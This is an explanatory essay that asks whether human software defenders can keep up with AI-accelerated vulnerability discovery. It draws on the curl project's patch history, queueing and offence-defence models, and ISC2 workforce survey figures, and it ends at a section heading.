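# Can the supply of human defenders keep pace with AI-enabled cyberattacks?

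## The work of defending software and what keeping pace means

Software security means keeping outsiders from using a program in ways its owners never agreed to. Much of the work concerns flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software or its settings that let someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another user's files or run code on a stranger's machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to break in or cause harm. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects users only after someone installs it.

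People still do most of the work needed to get from a flaw to an installed patch. AI systems can now find flaws and write exploits quickly and cheaply. This raises the question of whether the people who defend software and networks can do their part fast enough, through greater numbers, better training or better tools.

### One flaw from beginning to end

A minor flaw in curl is a convenient example because most of its history is public. curl is an open-source program (anyone may read and reuse its code) for transferring data over networks. Other software makers build its library, libcurl, into phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still works on it full time. In his blog post *The pressure* (2026), he put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

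The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-18924 in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers published flaws. According to the curl project's notice, *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), the mistake came in with version 7.44.0. It could make libcurl keep using memory it had already given up, but only in programs that relied on a feature called HTTP/2 server push. Developers create most flaws this way, by accident, and nothing happens for a long time; this one was in nearly a hundred releases.

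Then somebody finds the flaw. Independent researchers, companies' own testers and criminals all look for flaws by reading code, bombarding a program with malformed input until it crashes, or having an AI model do both. A shortage of skill and time used to slow this step more than any other. The AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to a strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on this work, that the speed of finding flaws had once limited progress in security but no longer did.

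Stephan Zeisberg reported the curl flaw on 5 August 2026. Honest finders mostly follow coordinated disclosure, which means they privately tell the people who can fix the flaw and delay publishing the details. According to Anthropic, the industry convention is to wait until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner. A report can stall at this stage when many products share the faulty code and someone has to bring their makers together. CERT/CC, an American centre that does this work, assigns it to a separate "coordinator" in its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

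The next step is triage, which means checking whether the reported flaw is real and how serious it is, then deciding what to do first. At a software vendor, the company's engineers do this. In an open-source project, the maintainers do it. They are often volunteers, and they look after the project and decide what goes into it. curl's security team had seven maintainers in September 2025, when Stenberg described their routine in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). On average, someone replied to a report within the hour. Several members then tested the claim, which took anything from hours to days, and they dismissed most reports because they found no security problem.

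Dismissing a report takes time too. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that a plausible report can force a maintainer to reconstruct unfamiliar code, work out whether an attacker controls the input, and run or refute the demonstration. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. At half an hour to two hours per report, they estimate that checking all 112 would take 56 to 224 hours of expert time, or roughly two and a half to ten hours per real flaw. The time per report is an assumption, so the estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

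Maintainers can also no longer take a well-written report as a sign of a careful author. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research on AI-written reports, notes that inexperienced or hostile reporters can now generate reports that follow all the conventions. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports, on security and otherwise, from 101 open-source projects. It found that AI had played some part in 0.7% of those from 2024 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026.

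If the flaw is real, someone must write the patch, work out which versions contain the mistake, draft a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. Few people can do this for any given program. For example, Stenberg himself wrote the patches for five of seven low-severity flaws that outsiders had found in curl and that the project published on 14 October 2026. Anthropic found that serious flaws reported by its programme took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

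A finished patch then waits for the next release, which curl normally ships every eight weeks. Version 8.22.0 removed Zeisberg's flaw on 2 September, only four weeks after the report. About a week before a release, curl's team privately warns the Linux distributions, which package open-source programs into complete operating systems.

For most users nothing has changed at that point. Two days after the release, Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) still showed the fix as pending in all three versions listed. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, the tracking page of a large volunteer-run distribution, showed the fix in Debian's two development branches but listed two established releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. By then a test version of curl's next release had reached the newest branch. Leaving a low-severity flaw for later may well have been sensible, because distributions have limited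 hours.

Each organisation's IT and security staff then have to install the patch. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists the steps: rank the patch against others, schedule it, obtain it, confirm that it is genuine, test it, install it, restart what needs restarting, and check that it took effect. Staff may have to wait for a planned outage, or for a manufacturer to recertify a machine that lives depend on. Installing quickly gives attackers less time, while testing lowers the risk that the patch itself breaks something, and organisations have argued over this trade-off for decades. Many of them already could not keep up with patching in 2022, well before the present wave of AI-found flaws.

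Sometimes an attacker breaks in before the organisation has installed a patch. Incident responders then investigate, remove the intruder and restore the systems. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that the organisation will probably still have to install the missing patch, along with every earlier patch it depends on, and perhaps rebuild its systems from scratch.

### Four groups of defenders

The work of defending software falls to vendors' engineers, volunteer maintainers, organisations' IT and security staff, and incident responders. Counting them together as "the cybersecurity workforce" is of little use for judging whether they can clear flaws, because the four groups know different things, work for different employers and have permission to change different systems.

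wolfSSL is a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Anthropic used its model to find a flaw in the library that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A bank that depends on wolfSSL could not have lent the project a spare network analyst, someone who watches traffic for signs of intrusion, to approve the fix. The analyst would not know the code or the mathematics, and the project would have no reason to let a stranger change the code. Similarly, a wolfSSL developer could not walk into the bank and restart its payment servers.

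Stenberg met the same problem from the maintainers' side in 2026. A large American power company had found an outdated copy of libcurl on its Windows machines and asked the curl team to upgrade it. The team could not, because another application had installed the file and only whoever built that application knew how to upgrade the copy. A wrong guess would probably have crashed the application. A patch already existed, but the company had no one who could trace the file to its owner.

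These are separate labour markets, in that a surplus of workers in one does little to relieve a shortage in another. The separation weakens over the long run as people retrain, and some staff do both security monitoring and incident response. Money can also move between the markets faster than people can. Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. But when the maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, while promising to keep serving paying customers, Stenberg recorded no new customers.

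Who owns the code matters as much as pay. Companies that used Anthropic's scanning tool on their own code fixed flaws faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies being able to change their own code without sending a report to a volunteer and waiting.

### Defensive capacity

Labour supply, for the purpose of this question, consists of four quantities: headcount, skill, hours and output per person. Multiplied together they give defensive capacity, the work that defenders complete per unit of time:

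capacity = headcount × share of people with the needed skill × hours each spends per week × tasks completed per hour

(Output per person appears here as an hourly rate, so that hours do not count twice.)

An example with invented numbers shows how the product behaves. Suppose all seven people on a security team like curl's have the right skill, each spends ten hours a week on reports, and a report takes ten hours of work from first reading to published advisory. The team can handle seven reports a week. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four a week, well within that capacity. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day. At nine a week, the imaginary team would fall behind by two reports every week, or about a hundred a year. It could keep up by adding two maintainers, by having each of the seven work thirteen hours a week on reports, or by cutting the time per report to under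 eight hours.

Because the quantities multiply, a very low value in one offsets high values in the others. Ten recruits who cannot read the code add nothing to the seven. Surveys of the profession often report a workforce gap, which is the number of security staff organisations say they need minus the number available, and so measures only headcount. A skills gap is a missing ability in an existing team, whatever its size. AI tools for defenders mainly increase output per hour, though they may also lower the skill a task demands. Hours have the firmest limit. Stenberg typically worked fifty hours a week on curl before the reports multiplied, and in *The pressure* he wrote that he was working more than ever and might soon have to cut back.

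Each step in handling a software flaw has its own capacity, and the slowest step limits how soon a patch reaches users. For example, faster triage at curl would not have helped the power company.

### Three speeds

Whether defenders keep pace depends on how three speeds compare: how fast flaws reach defenders, how fast defenders clear them, and how fast attackers use them. When flaws arrive faster than defenders clear them, the backlog of known flaws not yet dealt with grows without limit.

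A backlog of patches can be dangerous even when it isn't growing. An IT department that receives and installs ten patches a week, with eighty always waiting, takes eight weeks to reach each one if staff install them in order. If attackers need one week to turn a published flaw into an exploit, they have seven weeks to use it before the patch is installed. Keeping pace therefore means installing patches as fast as they arrive and installing each one before attackers can exploit the flaw.

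Staff do not have to apply patches in order, which is the strongest reason to think that modest capacity might suffice. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that only about 1% of the flaws catalogued in 2025 were confirmed as exploited by the end of that year. A department that could identify those flaws could leave most of the queue alone, but this is difficult because confirmation often comes after the damage. Souppaya and Scarfone consider it infeasible for organisations to assess every new flaw individually, and advise them to decide in advance how they will respond to each kind.

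Attackers can also get in without exploiting software flaws. The telecoms company Verizon traced 20% of the breaches in its 2025 study to exploited flaws and 22% to abused credentials, such as stolen passwords. Even perfect patching would therefore leave incident responders with plenty of work.

### Unreported flaws and unpatched flaws

AI affects two kinds of flaw differently. The first is a flaw that nobody has reported to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. An attack that uses such a flaw is called a zero-day attack. Attackers and defenders compete to find these flaws first, and AI makes searching easier for both. When defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who has updated. Pesoli and colleagues warn that a flaw that has sat in public code for twenty years may have been in private use for ten of them.

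The other kind is the published flaw that users have not yet patched. Attackers don't have to search for it, because the advisory describes it and the patch shows which lines were faulty. They only need to build the exploit, and AI shortens that work. Searching for more flaws doesn't help defenders against these attacks, so they have to install the patch or use a stopgap such as switching off the affected feature.

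VulnCheck counted 884 software flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them, or about 256, on or before the day the flaw was published in the CVE catalogue, so users had little or no warning. Users had at least some time to act on the other 628 or so. The true share of zero-days is probably higher, since skilled intruders who use them quietly leave few records.

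A flaw passes from one kind to the other when its finder reports it and the maintainers publish a patch. Each new patch makes work for the people who must install it, and until they do, more attackers know about the flaw than before.

The question became pressing in the spring of 2026, when valid reports of software flaws rose sharply. On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month, and that checking, disclosing and patching them now limited progress. Four days later Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl had twelve confirmed flaws awaiting publication halfway through its release cycle, a record for the project.

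## Models of attack, discovery and patching

Security scholars were debating whether attack or defence is easier long before AI could write exploits. The offence-defence balance, as they call it, is the effort an attack takes compared with the effort needed to prevent it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sees no single answer for AI because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict is less useful than asking whether and how AI shifts the balance. Several common arguments about that shift seem conclusive in words but weaken or reverse when expressed quantitatively.

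### One flaw against all of them

The most familiar argument is that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must close every one. Suppose a company's systems contain 100 flaws, and staff have an independent 95% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. The chance that they fix all 100 in time is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Bigger systems contain more flaws, so their odds are worse.

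Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University accepted this reasoning in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a policy brief from International Security, but objected that it leaves out organisations. Developers can check for common errors before release, and defenders have complete access to their own systems while attackers see only parts. Slayton attributed most of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders.

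The attacker's goal matters because breaking in is rarely enough to achieve it. An intruder who needs ten further steps to reach something valuable, with an 80% chance of staying unnoticed at each, succeeds about 11% of the time. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iranian uranium centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the money went on learning how the centrifuges worked, which engineers tend to know without writing it down. AI makes flaws easier to find but probably helps much less with that kind of knowledge. The argument that an attacker needs only one flaw still mostly holds for theft or extortion, where the goal is simple.

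### Running out of flaws

Defenders have a hope of their own. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, they might find and fix all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this as a search in which both sides look for the same hidden flaws:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws. A and D are the attacker's and defender's search efforts, measured by the number of flaws each expects to find. S is the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed the flaw the attacker found, so S is 0.9. If each side finds five, S is 5 × 5/10 = 2.5. S falls to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten.

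When both sides search harder for flaws, attackers gain at first, and defenders gain once they can find more than half of them. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) likewise forecasts that AI will give attackers openings in the short term and defenders an advantage in the long term.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which favours the defender because a fix then removes a flaw the attacker had also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this might offset attackers' early gains, and called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

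The favorable outcome depends on two more assumptions. One is that defenders fix every flaw they find. Suppose instead that D counts only the flaws defenders have fixed. If both sides have found all ten flaws and defenders have fixed five, the attacker can use 10 × 5/10 = 5 flaws, twice the earlier peak. Only more fixing can lower that number, because both sides have already found every flaw.

The other assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines what happens with and without it. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the logic does not depend on that. If the list of possible attacks is fixed, each unrepaired one has at least some minimum chance of discovery in every round of testing, and defenders repair whatever they find without undoing earlier repairs, they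 will eventually cover the whole list. For 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of finishing. If the list keeps growing, defenders still get to each particular attack eventually, but they may never have all of them covered at once, so intruders may always have one they can use.

Ordinary software is much closer to the growing list. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the stock of undiscovered flaws as a pool that refills:

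change in hidden flaws = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways

Flaws also disappear when developers rewrite or retire old code. If developers introduce no new flaws, faster discovery eventually uses up the existing ones. Otherwise, the rate of discovery settles near the rate of introduction, however good the search tools become, so the long-run workload depends on how many flaws developers create.

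Nobody knows whether AI will increase or reduce the total number of software flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI review before release to reduce the number of flaws per line of code, but take no position on whether this will offset the flaws in the extra code that AI helps people write. They also point out that most of the code now running is old, and that at the time of publication AI systems were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

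### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve turns in the defenders' favour only if defenders invest. Murphy and Stone mainly argue that many will not invest, or will invest too late. They call these defenders "trailing-edge organisations", meaning companies that run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

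Most such companies escape serious harm, and Murphy and Stone think this is because skilled attackers are scarce. Suppose a break-in at a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $40,000, for an expected return of $2,000. An attacker whose time costs $5,000 will leave the firm alone, but if AI cuts that cost to $500, the same firm becomes worth attacking.

Their main case study is Equifax, a large credit agency that knew of the danger. In March 2017 the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, a framework for building web applications. Equifax circulated the warning and patched its other affected systems within days, but staff missed one old web application. Intruders got in through it on 13 May and stayed until 30 July, taking records on about 148 million Americans. The company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended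 an accurate inventory and automated patching, but Equifax had not followed the advice.

Murphy and Stone say that an AI system keeping the inventory would probably have found that application, but they question how quickly such tools will reach the organisations that need them. Code review tools work in much the same way everywhere because companies use a fairly small number of programming languages, but someone has to adapt network inventories and monitoring to each company's mix of machines. Companies also tend to raise security spending after an attack. A single company can then hire the people it needs, but if attacks rise across the economy at once, many companies will be competing for the same few people.

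This is the most persuasive of the verbal arguments, because it needs no assumption about who has the better AI. But trailing organisations benefit without any effort when the makers of their phones or cloud services fix flaws centrally. Some may also be right that a breach would cost them less than preventing it, although customers bear much of the harm. Murphy and Stone also wrote in August 2025 that the speed of writing fixes was not what held most systems back, but the flood of reports in 2026 has made that view harder to defend for open-source projects.

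Others have reached similar conclusions about who gains. An essay in Lawfare argues that automation makes the least difference when state-sponsored intruders attack large, well-funded organisations, which have the data to make defensive AI work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) extends the point to countries, saying that those without access to the strongest models may fall behind just as trailing companies do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) adds that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again, whereas a defender who installs a faulty patch may shut down the payroll system.

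### Flaws as a queue

None of these arguments settles how much capacity is enough. For that, researchers have turned to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Three papers from 2026 apply it to software flaws, and since two of the researchers, Abdullah Etcibasi and Emre Koksal of Ohio State University, worked on all three, the papers are best read as one line of work. The basic equation in Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, is:

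N(t+1) = [N(t) + V(t) − N_d(t)]⁺

N(t) is the backlog at time t, V(t) is the number of flaws that arrive during the next interval, and N_d(t) is the number that defenders clear. The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero, since defenders cannot fix flaws that have not arrived. A department with 80 flaws waiting that receives 12 and clears 10 in a week ends with 82.

The number of defenders who can work at once, each on one flaw, is m, and the total number of flaws they can complete per unit of time is b. Output per person is therefore b/m, which can differ greatly between organisations with the same m. In the capacity formula given earlier, m corresponds to the headcount with the needed skill, and b/m combines the other two factors, hours and tasks per hour.

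The equation also shows that a backlog grows without limit when flaws arrive faster than b, because the team is already working at full capacity. It does so even when flaws arrive at an average rate of exactly b, if arrivals are irregular, because staff cannot save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

Delays can also be long when flaws arrive slightly more slowly than a team can repair them. In the simplest version of the model, with one repair channel and random arrivals, the average time from joining the queue to leaving it is 1/(μ − γ), where μ is the repair rate and γ the arrival rate. If the team can repair one flaw a day and 0.8 arrive, a flaw takes an average of five days to pass through. At 0.9 arrivals a day it takes ten days, and at 0.95 it takes twenty. A small increase in capacity can likewise shorten the delay considerably. At 0.8 arrivals a day, raising capacity by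 a fifth, from 1.0 to 1.2 repairs a day, halves the average time from five days to two and a half.

Combining the queue with Faghani's refilling pool shows the effect of a sudden improvement in search tools. Suppose a project has 200 hidden flaws and developers add two a week. Searchers find 1% of the hidden flaws each week, which is also two, and maintainers can fix four. If AI raises the weekly find rate to 8%, searchers find 16 flaws in the first week and fewer each week after that, as the pool shrinks towards 25. Discoveries exceed the maintainers' capacity for about 24 weeks, by which time about 100 flaws are waiting to be fixed. The maintainers do not clear this backlog until about week 87, although they had twice the capacity they needed before the surge. With a capacity of two a week, they would never catch up.

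Faghani assumes that overload also makes triage worse, so that dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones when reports exceed what the triage team can handle. This is plausible, but Faghani chose the strength of the effect and did not measure it. The same is true of the rest of the simulation, which followed 260 connected systems over 70 time steps.

In that simulation, Faghani compared two defences in a network built around a few hubs, with discovery running at eight times its normal speed. One scenario doubled repair capacity, and the other weakened the links between systems by 60%, as a company does when it divides its network into separate sections. In the results table, intruders ended up with about 66% of the network, weighted by importance, when repair capacity doubled, 83% when only the links were weaker, and 62% with both changes. The abstract gives the opposite ranking, saying that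 such division can limit the spread of an intrusion more effectively than faster repair alone. Because the inputs are invented, the order of the results matters more than the percentages, and it supports adding repair capacity first.

### Doubling AI on both sides

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example in which AI helps attackers and defenders equally but still leaves defenders worse off.

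In the model, new flaws appear at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. Defenders discover each flaw at a rate of 0.25, or after four units on average, and add it to a patching queue that can clear 1.0 flaws per unit. Because new flaws keep arriving, the effective patching rate is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.20, so a flaw spends five units in the queue on average. Until a flaw is patched, new attackers find it at a rate of 0.4, and each active attacker draws in others at a rate of 0.4. Each attacker exploits the flaw once and leaves, at a rate of 0.25. Apart from attackers who find the flaw on their own, the number of attackers therefore grows at a net rate of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 per active attacker.

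The quantity of interest is D, the average number of exploits a flaw suffers before defenders patch it. Write κ for attacker growth (0.15), δ for the discovery rate (0.25), p for the effective patching rate (0.20), θ for the rate at which each attacker exploits and leaves (0.25), and λ₀ for the arrival of newcomers (0.4). As long as δ and p both exceed κ, the formula is:

g = δp / [(p − κ)(δ − κ)]

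D = (θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/p − 1/δ]

With these numbers, g = 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 10. Then D = (0.10/0.15) × (9/0.15 − 5 − 4) = 0.667 × 51 = 34.

Now AI doubles what each side can do. Defenders discover at 0.50 and patch at 2.0, so the effective patching rate rises to 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.20. Attackers arrive and draw in others twice as fast, at 0.8, but still leave at 0.25, so their net growth rate rises to 0.55, nearly four times what it was. The effective patching rate is well above that growth rate, but the discovery rate, at 0.50, is now below it, so the average number of exploits has no upper bound.

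This happens because of the flaws that defenders have not yet discovered. In each unit of time, the share of flaws still undiscovered falls to 61% of its previous value, while the number of attackers on each one grows by 73%. The product of the two grows by about 5% per unit, so the remaining flaws add more exploits to the average even as they become rarer. Before the doubling, the product fell by about 9% per unit.

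Only the average is unbounded. Each flaw is exploited a finite number of times, and most only a few times, but extreme cases make the average infinite. Under the doubled rates, about one flaw in 22,000 stays undiscovered for 20 units of time, ten times the average, and by then about 87,000 attackers are working on it in the model. By 40 units there are more than five billion. Real attackers are limited in number and lose interest. In a second version of the model in the same paper, interest fades and the average always stays finite. The infinite result is most useful as a warning that a few long-hidden flaws could come to cause most of the damage.

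The result is also sensitive to what exactly doubles. Cosandal and colleagues kept the creation of flaws and the speed of each attacker fixed, to isolate the effect they were studying. Putting other choices into their formula changes the outcome:

| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attacker recruitment, discovery and patching (the published case) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unbounded |
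| The same, plus the speed at which attackers exploit and leave | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All of these, plus the creation of flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the third case, faster attackers do less damage because the model assumes that each attacker exploits a flaw once and then goes away. That assumption does not suit a criminal group that uses the same flaw against hundreds of companies. In the last case, everything happens twice as fast. Each flaw is still exploited 34 times, but there are twice as many flaws, so exploits per unit of time double.

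Cosandal and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion about where to put effort. The slower of discovery and patching sets the limit, and the best division of a fixed total makes discovery equal to effective patching. In the doubled case, this means moving effort from patching to discovery until discovery and effective patching both run at 0.85, which lowers the average number of exploits per flaw from unbounded to about 3.8. The shift requires no extra effort in total, but most people who install patches cannot search code for flaws, just as a bank's network analyst cannot repair a cryptography library.

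Discovery is the bottleneck in this example, whereas Anthropic and curl were limited by patching in 2026, when discovery sped up and patching did not. In that case, if patching capacity stays at 1.0, the formula keeps effective patching at 0.20, and attacker growth of 0.55 exceeds it no matter how quickly defenders discover flaws.

### Fourfold AI, on one side or both

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) study a similar question with a simpler model in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. Each flaw leaves the backlog when defenders patch it or an attacker first exploits it, whichever comes first. Defenders patch at a fixed total rate, but exploits become more frequent as the backlog grows because attackers have more flaws to choose from.

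In the starting case, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders patch up to 2.5, and attackers succeed 2.06 times. If AI makes everything four times faster, the typical backlog does not change, but successful exploits quadruple to 8.24. If AI speeds up only the arrival of flaws and the attackers, exploits rise to 13.23, or 6.4 times the starting figure.

These figures are somewhat too low by the model's own rules. Every flaw in the model ends up either patched or exploited, so if five arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must be exploited. The same subtraction gives at least 10 when both sides have AI and at least 17.5 when only attackers do. The ranking stays the same, but the penalty for defenders who go without AI rises slightly, to seven times the starting figure.

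Exploits quadruple under equal AI because Yun and colleagues assume that four times as many flaws arrive. Attackers win about 41% of their races against defenders both before and after AI. If the extra flaws are old ones that better tools have uncovered, arrivals should fall again as the pool of old flaws shrinks, as in Faghani's model. If they are new flaws in a larger body of AI-written code, the rise will last.

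Yun and colleagues also compared their queue model with records of 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024. The model's estimate of the number of people at work stayed between 220 and 250, while the number of flaws they cleared per unit of time ranged from about 30 to 270. Most flaws left the queue quickly, but very long delays were much more common than the simple models predict.

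The October example assumes that such long delays become exponentially rare. With delays like those in Google's records, the average number of exploits would be infinite for any positive attacker growth, because the number of attackers would grow exponentially while the probability of longer delays would fall more slowly. This is another reason not to read much into the exact point at which the formula breaks down, and a reason to look for the oldest items in a backlog, which don't show up in average patching times.

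Timing can matter as much as total effort. In a simulation driven by the same records, a learning algorithm cut the average backlog by more than 90% on the same total budget by shifting patching effort towards the periods of greatest need. This worked because the model applies only a modest penalty for changing the rate of work, but a volunteer project cannot easily ask for triple the hours in March and correspondingly fewer in June.

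### A logistics firm's tickets

Models of this kind need a figure for capacity, and organisations seldom have one. Etcibasi and colleagues tried to recover it from records of when work arrived and when staff finished it. One of their datasets came from a large logistics company and covered its security tickets, meaning individual alerts or requests for staff to deal with, from 2019 to early 2025. The company also had its own records of staffing and output, which allowed a check:

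| Period | Staff, recorded | Staff, estimated | Tickets closed per day, recorded | Tickets closed per day, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2019 | 119.7 | 129 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 106.0 | 107 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| April 2020 to February 2025 | 103.5 | 107 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

The paper's summary claims an accuracy of 91 to 96%, but only some of the estimates in its table are that accurate. The staffing estimates are off by 0.9%, 3.4% and 7.8%, although the text says all three are within 5%. Two of the output estimates are off by 2% and 10%, but the one for the middle period, 32.9 tickets a day against a recorded 23.6, is about 39% too high. The method seems to estimate headcount fairly well but output unreliably, at least in a period when conditions were changing.

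In the recorded data, staff numbers fell by 14% between the first period and the last, while tickets closed per day fell by 53%. Each person closed a ticket about every 3.6 days in 2019 and about every 6.7 days after April 2020. A prediction based only on staff numbers would have greatly overestimated the work completed.

The weekly number of incoming tickets also fell, from about 200 (roughly 29 a day) to about 100 (roughly 14 a day), so the data do not show that the staff became half as productive. A team that keeps up with its work closes as many tickets as arrive, whatever its capacity. After 2020 the company's staff may have had less to do, or they may have spent the time on other work that the tickets do not record. The number of tickets closed measures capacity only when there is always more work waiting.

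In 2025 the company introduced more sensitive detection software, and tickets rose towards 500 a week, which might have tested the limits of its staff. Etcibasi and colleagues left that period out to study more typical conditions. If the staff could close at most 33 tickets a day, the highest rate in the table, they would have closed about 230 a week, and the backlog would have grown by about 270 a week. The number they actually closed would be better evidence of defensive capacity than the data from the six calm years before.

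### Equal severity, fixed flaw creation and invented multipliers

Most of these models treat every flaw alike. Yun and colleagues say so explicitly, and Cosandal and colleagues have defenders patch flaws in the order they are discovered. In Yun and colleagues' model, every flaw that defenders fail to patch eventually leads to an exploit. VulnCheck confirmed exploitation for only a tiny share of the flaws catalogued in 2025, so the absolute numbers of exploits in these papers mean little.

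An endless backlog is less dangerous if staff can fix the dangerous flaws first. The department in the earlier example receives 12 flaws a week and clears 10. If a fifth of them, 2.4 a week, are dangerous, and staff can recognise those and drop everything else to fix them, then in the simple queue a dangerous flaw takes on average 1/(10 − 2.4) weeks to clear, or about a day. The backlog of harmless flaws still grows by two a week indefinitely. Staff must still work out which flaws are dangerous, which gets harder when reports arrive faster than anyone can read them.

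The AI multipliers of two, four and eight are also assumptions rather than measurements, chosen to show how a system responds. The papers apply each factor evenly to activities that AI probably speeds up by very different amounts. Trials of AI tools for defenders have measured some gains on particular tasks, but the models require the gain for the whole process from report to repair. The rate at which new flaws are created matters just as much, and the models either hold it fixed or scale it by the same assumed factor.

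These models also count a flaw as gone once their defenders have patched it, but real users remain exposed until they install the patch. If the maintainers in the earlier surge example double their capacity from four fixes a week to eight, they clear their backlog after about 25 weeks instead of 87. A company that uses all of this code and can install five patches a week could keep up with four fixes a week, but not with eight. By the end of the 25 weeks it has about 75 patches waiting, all for flaws that are already public.

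## Surveys and statistics on the size of the security workforce

Organisations have tried harder to measure headcount than any other part of defensive capacity. *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) gives the best-known estimate, a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million security staff. It is the 2024 edition of an annual study by ISC2, a non-profit membership body that certifies security professionals. ISC2 left the estimate out of its next study, in 2025. The number is large mainly because of how ISC2 calculated it, and it is a poor guide to how fast anyone can fix security flaws.

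### How ISC2 estimated the gap

In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research firm Forrester ran an online survey of 15,852 people who were responsible for security at their workplaces. ISC2 combined the answers with business and employment statistics to estimate the American security workforce. It then used the American result as a baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable count. The worldwide total came to 5,468,173 workers, 0.1% more than in 2023, when the workforce had grown by 8.7%. Numbers rose in the Middle East and Africa (7.4%) and in the Asia-Pacific region (3.8%), and fell in North America (2.7%), Latin America (0.9%) and Europe (0.7%).

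ISC2 calculated the workforce gap with this formula:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

A hypothetical country has 100,000 security workers, but its organisations want 150,000. If 12,000 people enter the field over the year and 7,000 leave, the workforce gap is 50,000 − 5,000 = 45,000. ISC2 estimated the global gap at 4,763,963 in 2024, 19.1% more than in 2023.

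Because the formula subtracts one large number from another, small changes in the answers have a large effect on the gap. If organisations in the invented country wanted 5% more staff, or 157,500, the gap would grow by 17%, to 52,500. Layoffs also widen the gap. If a bank dismisses ten analysts but still says it needs them, the gap grows by ten, even though those analysts are now looking for work.

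ISC2's estimates of the security workforce (5.5 million) and the shortage of workers (4.8 million) do not cover the same countries. ISC2 included the needs of China and India in the shortage but left their workers out of the workforce, for lack of reliable statistics. The ratio of the two figures, 87%, is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the world's security workforce needs to grow.

The workforce figure also counts people, but capacity depends on their hours too. Only 19% of respondents spent their whole working week on security, and about a third spent less than half of it. The midpoints of the survey's bands give an average of roughly 63% of a week. If that average held for all 5.5 million people, they would supply the hours of about 3.4 million full-time staff. Few of those hours would go to dealing with security flaws. Governance and risk management was the main focus for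 16% of respondents and managing security for 14%, compared with 4% for secure system development, 3% for vulnerability management and 3% for incident response.

### From headcount to skills

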